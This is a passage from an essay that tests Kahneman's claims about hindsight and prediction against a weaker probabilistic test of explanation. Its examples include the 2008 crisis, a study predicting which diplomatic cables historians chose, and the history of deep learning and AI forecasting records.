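These objections leave room for a weaker, probabilistic test. An explanation passes if the cause it names made the event more likely than it would otherwise have been:

P(E | C, K) > P(E | not C, K),

where E is the event, C is the cause and K is the other circumstances, which are the same on both sides. To check this, researchers look for C in new cases before they know the results, and see whether E is more common where C is present. C must also be a real cause, since pushing a barometer's needle down doesn't bring rain.

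The mayor's syphilis passes this test because it raised his chance of paresis from zero to something small. Good leadership also passes if Kahneman's 60% is right. A philosopher such as Wesley Salmon would find even this test too strict. In Salmon's early account, an explanation of a patient's quick recovery can cite everything relevant to it, including a resistant infection that made recovery less likely. In ordinary speech, though, people would say the patient recovered despite the infection.

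The weaker test changes what Kahneman can conclude about success stories. Suppose a better search method raised a new company's chance of becoming a giant from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The method would explain a good deal about why such companies succeed, but anyone who predicted success for one of them would still be wrong 99 times out of 100. Kahneman is right that the story would not have made Google's success predictable. Readers can still learn from it, but only by looking at many companies with the same advantage, including those that failed.

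### Did anyone know about the 2008 crisis?

Kahneman objects to people who say they "knew" the 2008 financial crisis was coming. He says some people thought it was coming but could not show it conclusively at the time. He infers that the crisis was not knowable, because many intelligent, well-informed people were watching the economy closely and did not expect a catastrophe.

The fact that many experts missed something is only weak evidence that it was hard to see. The evidence is stronger if they worked independently and had good reasons to want to be right, but experts can all rely on the same faulty model or overlook the same data. For example, every investor in a fund may miss a fraud that would be obvious to anyone who checked whether the trades took place.

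Asking whether the crisis was knowable also leaves out the possibilities between certainty and ignorance. Someone who gave a severe crisis a 30% chance within three years, when most forecasters gave it 3%, did not know it would happen, but might still have had much better reasons than everyone else and might have been right to sell. By the weaker test, an explanation of the crisis can be good even if it would have justified only a 30% forecast.

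Kahneman's advice about the word "knew" is more persuasive. People use it only for beliefs that turned out to be true, so they hear about the successful warnings and forget the false alarms. Someone who predicts a crash every year will eventually be right. "I thought it was likely" is more accurate, and it prompts the listener to ask how likely and how often the speaker had thought so before. But banning "knew" completely would go too far. If a lender invented the incomes on its loan applications, its managers knew that the loans were bad, and this matters in deciding whom to blame.

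### Recognising history as it happens

Kahneman makes a similar claim about 10 July 2001, when the CIA learned that al-Qaeda might be planning a major attack. Its director took the news to the national security adviser rather than the president. Ben Bradlee of *The Washington Post* later said it seemed elementary to go straight to the president with a story that was going to dominate history. Kahneman replies that nobody could have known on 10 July how important the story would become.

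The philosopher Arthur Danto gave a general argument for this view in 1965. He imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that has happened so far. Even this chronicler could not say which events future historians will find important, because that depends on what happens next. For example, the storming of the Bastille is important largely because of the revolution that followed.

In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats and officials sent between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of them for the official record of US foreign policy. The researchers tried to predict those choices with a score for how important each cable had seemed at the time, built from 22 labels such as secrecy and urgency, and with a machine-learning model that also used the cables' text. They trained the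 model on cables from 1973 to 1978 and tested both methods on the about 322,000 cables from 1979, of which the historians had chosen 168.

| Method | Chosen cables found | Chosen cables missed | False alarms | Share of flagged cables that historians chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from labels | 17 | 151 | 753 | 2.2% |
| Trained model | 27 | 141 | 173 | 13.5% |

Both methods did badly by Kahneman's strict standard, since even the trained model missed 84% of the cables that historians chose. But historians chose only about 1 in 1,900 cables, and a cable that the model flagged was about 260 times as likely to be chosen as one picked at random. A cable with a high score from its labels was about 42 times as likely. Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was substantively correct, but they reject the claim that historical importance can't be predicted at all.

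The true accuracy may be higher. Of the model's 173 false alarms, 83 were about the same subjects as cables it had correctly flagged, and the historians may have wanted only one or two cables on each subject. Counting those 83 as correct would raise the share of correct flags from 13.5% to 55%. The score from labels is also an imperfect measure of what diplomats believed, because a cable can be secret and urgent without anyone expecting historians to care about it.

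One of the chosen cables that the model ranked lowest was part of a review of a government policy against hiring gay people. Its sender had classed it as administrative, and it was the only one like it in the official volumes for those years. Risi and colleagues write that scholars can now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights. A reader could have picked it out at the time only by foreseeing both how attitudes would change and that historians would want to understand the change.

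## The story of deep learning's rise, checked against the record

The story of deep learning's success is unusually easy to check, because researchers left contest results, papers and written forecasts from before anyone knew how it would turn out. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, uses neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. In a deep network, these units are arranged in several layers. Training adjusts the strength of the connections, example by example, until the network gives the right answers.

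In the familiar version, two professors publish a book in 1969 that kills neural network research. A few believers keep working through decades of neglect. In 2012 AlexNet, a network from the University of Toronto, proves them right by winning a contest on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Further progress then comes from bigger models, more data and more computing power. *The Perceptron*, an article in the university magazine IISc Connect, gives scientific rivalry as a key reason why neural networks took nearly half a century to show their power.

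In a 2024 essay, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, summed up deep learning's rise in three words: "deep learning worked". Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, objects that this turns contested decisions, rival research programmes and enormous investments into a brute fact, like gravity. That is a little harsh, because Altman goes on to say that deep learning got predictably better with scale and that people put increasing resources into it. Whether "predictably" is accurate depends on what people predicted beforehand.

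### What the 1969 book did

The book was *Perceptrons*, by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT. Perceptrons are a simple kind of network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable connections cannot do certain tasks.

The best-known example is telling whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, differ. Suppose a single unit outputs yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t, where w₁ and w₂ are adjustable weights and t is a threshold. It must output no for (0, 0), so t cannot be negative. It must output yes for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. Their sum then exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the unit wrongly outputs yes for (1, 1) too. A second layer solves the problem. One unit is active when at least one input is 1, another is active when both are, and the output is yes when only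 the first unit is active.

Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, found that Minsky and Papert's book came late in the dispute. Their arguments were already circulating by the mid-1960s. Rosenblatt's side knew about the limits of single-layer networks and was trying to train networks with more layers, with little success. Some researchers had already left the field, including a group at the Stanford Research Institute that moved into robotics. Minsky and Papert offered only a pessimistic "intuitive judgement" about multilayer networks, yet many people took the book as proof that the whole approach was hopeless.

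Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes that reading to the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach of programming computers with explicit symbols and rules. Symbolic AI had the money, the computers and the leading laboratories. His thesis contains some support for this. Neural network research nearly vanished in the United States, where those laboratories were, but stayed relatively strong in Europe, mostly as a way of studying the brain. The theorems were equally true in both places, so they cannot explain the difference. But Olazaran goes too far when he treats the outcome as social rather than technical. Nobody had a good way to train multilayer networks, which gave researchers a reason to leave the field whether or not they had read the book.

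Minsky and Papert also described the book differently as the popularity of neural networks changed. In 1981, when the networks were out of fashion, Minsky said that the book had put a stop to thousands of papers on perceptrons and that its trouble was being "too good". After neural networks became popular again, Papert (1988) complained in *One AI or Many?* that the standard history cast him and Minsky as the huntsman sent to kill Snow White, and pointed out that more than half the book was about surprising things perceptrons could do. Olazaran calls this change tactical. It may be, but the two accounts came from different men, and Papert also admitted to "some hostility" behind the research.

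Papert's essay is more useful as a dated record of what a well-informed sceptic believed. He thought that stories of powerful new networks were seriously exaggerated, and he did not expect either approach to win in the end. After 2,232 rounds of training, one network had just learned to tell whether two inputs differ. Papert noted that a believer could take this as proof that neural networks were alive, and a doubter could reply that they were barely alive. The same fact fit both stories, as Saddam Hussein's capture did in the two Bloomberg headlines.

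The familiar version leaves out this revival. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which trains a multilayer network by working backwards from its errors. Paul Werbos had developed a similar method in the 1970s but met resistance. By the mid-1990s banks were using Yann LeCun's networks to read cheques. But the networks did badly on larger images, and interest faded again. A book about single-layer networks can hardly explain this second decline, because by then researchers knew how to train networks with several layers.

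### Three visionaries

The journalist Timothy Lee tells the second half of the story in *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, published in Understanding AI in late 2024. He credits the boom to "three visionaries": Hinton, who spent decades promoting neural networks; Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet; and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia.

Li started ImageNet at Princeton in 2007, and a mentor told her she had taken the idea too far. She and a student calculated that labelling the pictures would take more than 18 years. Then she learned of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which cut the time to two years. From 2010 she ran a yearly contest on 1.4 million of the images. Support vector machines, an alternative to neural networks, won in 2010 and 2011 but barely improved in the second year. Li later wrote that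 it was "time to start wondering if we'd lost". In 2012 the five best guesses of AlexNet, a neural network, missed the correct label for 15.3% of images, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

AlexNet ran on Nvidia's graphics processors, chips that perform many small calculations at once. In 2006 Nvidia had announced CUDA, a platform for using these chips for work other than graphics. Huang hoped to attract scientists who simulated the weather or searched for oil. Investors disliked the expense, and by the end of 2008 Nvidia's shares had fallen 70%, though a financial crisis was also under way. In 2009 Hinton told a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia's cards, then asked the company for a free one, but it refused.

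On this evidence, only Hinton was betting on neural networks. Huang and Li were bold, but neither had neural networks in mind when they began. Calling all three visionaries wrongly credits Huang and Li with foreseeing deep learning's rise, as we would expect from the halo effect.

Different accounts can also credit different work. Schwarz (2025), in *In the hallways of Princeton*, a Princeton news article, gives a leading part to WordNet, the word database from which Li took ImageNet's categories. Schwarz credits both projects with "boldness and foresight", but the psychologist George Miller began WordNet in 1985 to study how the mind organises words, not to prepare for image recognition.

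Neither account mentions stubborn people whose projects failed. In 1981 Japan launched its Fifth Generation Project, a ten-year, $850 million programme that emphasised knowledge-based AI. It was at least as bold as ImageNet but did not bring the advances its planners hoped for. To find out whether boldness makes success more likely, one would have to count such projects too.

Lee draws two opposite lessons from AlexNet. One is to keep training larger models on more data, as the leading companies do. The other is to distrust conventional wisdom, which by 2024 favoured scaling. He thought there was "at least a chance" that scaling would stop bringing much improvement within a few years.

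AI has improved enormously since then, but it is hard to say how much of this came from scale. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that no company had yet carried out a substantially larger training run than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The group was very unsure of this because companies keep such figures secret. Total computing power had grown roughly as the group had expected. But o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had also raised the best score on a hard mathematics test from 2% to 24%. An advocate of scaling can therefore credit the extra computing power, while a contrarian can credit the new kind of training.

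### The case that it was coming anyway

Perhaps the researchers credited with the breakthrough hardly mattered, because several groups were moving towards the same result. Raschka's *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?* traces work on graphics processors back through papers from 2010, 2009 and 2006. AlexNet is a convolutional network, a type that applies the same small pattern detectors across a whole image. LeCun had described one with 60,000 adjustable connections in 1998, and AlexNet used much the same design with 60 million.

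A group in Lugano was especially close. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, presented a fast version of these networks for graphics processors 20 months before AlexNet's victory. In March 2012 the group's director, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2012), posted a list of contests its networks had won, including ones for handwriting and traffic signs. He wrote that in one of them, theirs was the only method to outperform humans. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013) puts the group's total at eight official contest wins by the end of 2012.

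If three groups each had an independent 40% chance of a breakthrough within a few years, the chance that at least one would succeed was 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. These figures are invented, and groups that read each other's papers are not independent. But the example shows how a breakthrough could have been likely even if each group needed luck and nobody could have predicted which one would succeed.

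However, an event can be likely without looking likely to the people involved. The Lugano group had published its results, but Li still thought of neural networks as a "dusty artifact" in a museum case. Even after AlexNet won, the audience disagreed about what the win meant. LeCun stood up and called it proof. Others wondered whether the method would also work for finding objects in a picture, and it took another year or two of experiments to persuade them. Schmidhuber's list also includes only victories, so it doesn't show how often the networks lost.

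One reader replied to Lee's article that conventional wisdom had been right all along, because the parts did not work until someone combined them. The reader is partly right. A researcher who gave up on neural networks in 2000, when there was too little data and computing power to train large ones, may have made a good decision. Calling it a mistake because of what happened in 2012 would be outcome bias.

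### Forecasts that someone later scored

Altman's "predictably" is accurate for one quantity. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured how badly language models predict text, using a score called the loss, and found that it fell smoothly as computing power grew:

L ∝ C^(−0.05),

where L is the loss and C is the computing power, used efficiently. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of about 11%. They expected larger models to keep improving, and they did. Their recipe was less successful. They advised spending most of any extra computing power on larger models, but Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that developers should increase the training data just as fast.

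Researchers cannot tell from a lower loss which problems a model will be able to solve, and forecasters found this much harder to predict than the loss itself. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) underestimated progress. The AI experts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters had not.

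A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that had answers by 2025. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts had given 8.6%. Across this and three other AI tests, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they are not separate surprises.

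The forecasters overestimated progress in carbon removal, so they were not simply cautious about technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that continued existing trends, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

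People who followed AI closely made better forecasts over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with the results at the end of 2025.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
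| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The mathematics forecast looks almost perfect, but 275 of the 413 forecasters answered after o3's score of 24% came out, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

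The AI Futures Project's own scenario, *AI 2027*, erred in the other direction. Published in April 2025, it described AI advancing rapidly towards superintelligence. When the project graded it in early 2026, it found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure depends on how the results are combined, since the median for individual predictions was 84%. The scenario had forecast a score of 85% on the software test by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast.

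With so many forecasters, some will look prescient whatever happens. If 413 people answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about four of them would get at least nine right. Three AI Futures Project staff members came 10th, 16th and 41st in the survey. That is less impressive if many of their colleagues also entered, and the group named only those who agreed to be named. If ten had entered and their scores were pure luck, there would be a 7% chance that three or more finished in the top tenth. Skill is the more likely explanation, but a few more years of forecasts would be much better evidence than one good ranking.

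Vague forecasts cannot be scored. In January 2025 Long Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult questions on which the best model scored 8%. They thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of the year. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the exam with tools. Phan and colleagues were right to expect rapid progress, but this score came almost eleven months after their deadline, so it doesn't show whether any model passed 50% in time. Even if we knew that, we couldn't score the forecast, because "plausible" could mean a 20% chance or a 70% one.

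### Where a trend stops

A recent result in mathematics shows how people can misjudge where a trend will end even when they have its direction right. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) by the school method takes about n³ steps. Over several decades, researchers lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. It cannot go below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be exactly 2.

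On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). OpenAI had published a method that reaches 9/4 in October, and the November paper adds a proof that no method can do better. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows would take about a billion steps, compared with 100 million if the exponent were 2.

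Anyone who had extended the trend would have been right that faster methods existed, but wrong to assume that the exponent would fall all the way to 2, the simplest possible limit. Mathematicians will probably soon have explanations that make 9/4 seem natural, and students who learn those explanations first may wonder why anyone expected 2. Scaling laws have the same weakness when used as forecasts, because a smooth curve doesn't show where it will flatten.

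### Which claims pass

Two claims in the story of deep learning pass the prediction test, Kahneman's strict standard for explanations. Anyone who knew Minsky and Papert's proofs could predict that a single-layer perceptron would fail at certain tasks, no matter how long it trained. From 2020, anyone who had read Kaplan and colleagues could predict that language models would get better at predicting text as developers used more computing power.

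The claim that data and graphics processors made AlexNet possible passes only the weaker test of whether a cause made the event more likely. Networks trained on graphics processors had already won other contests, so the advantage showed up in more than one case. But most experts still did not predict AlexNet's result in 2012. Hinton's persistence probably passes the same test, because a breakthrough is more likely if somebody is still working on the idea. How much more likely is unclear without a count of researchers who persisted with ideas that failed. Minsky and Papert's criticism may also have hastened the first decline, although the difficulty of training multilayer networks would have driven some researchers away anyway.

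The claim that Minsky and Papert's book killed neural networks is wrong, because the decline began before the book and research continued after it. The claim that three visionaries saw the boom coming is also wrong. So is "scale does the rest", if it means that people could predict what larger models would be able to do and when. In 2022, even experts put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by mid-2025 at less than 10%.
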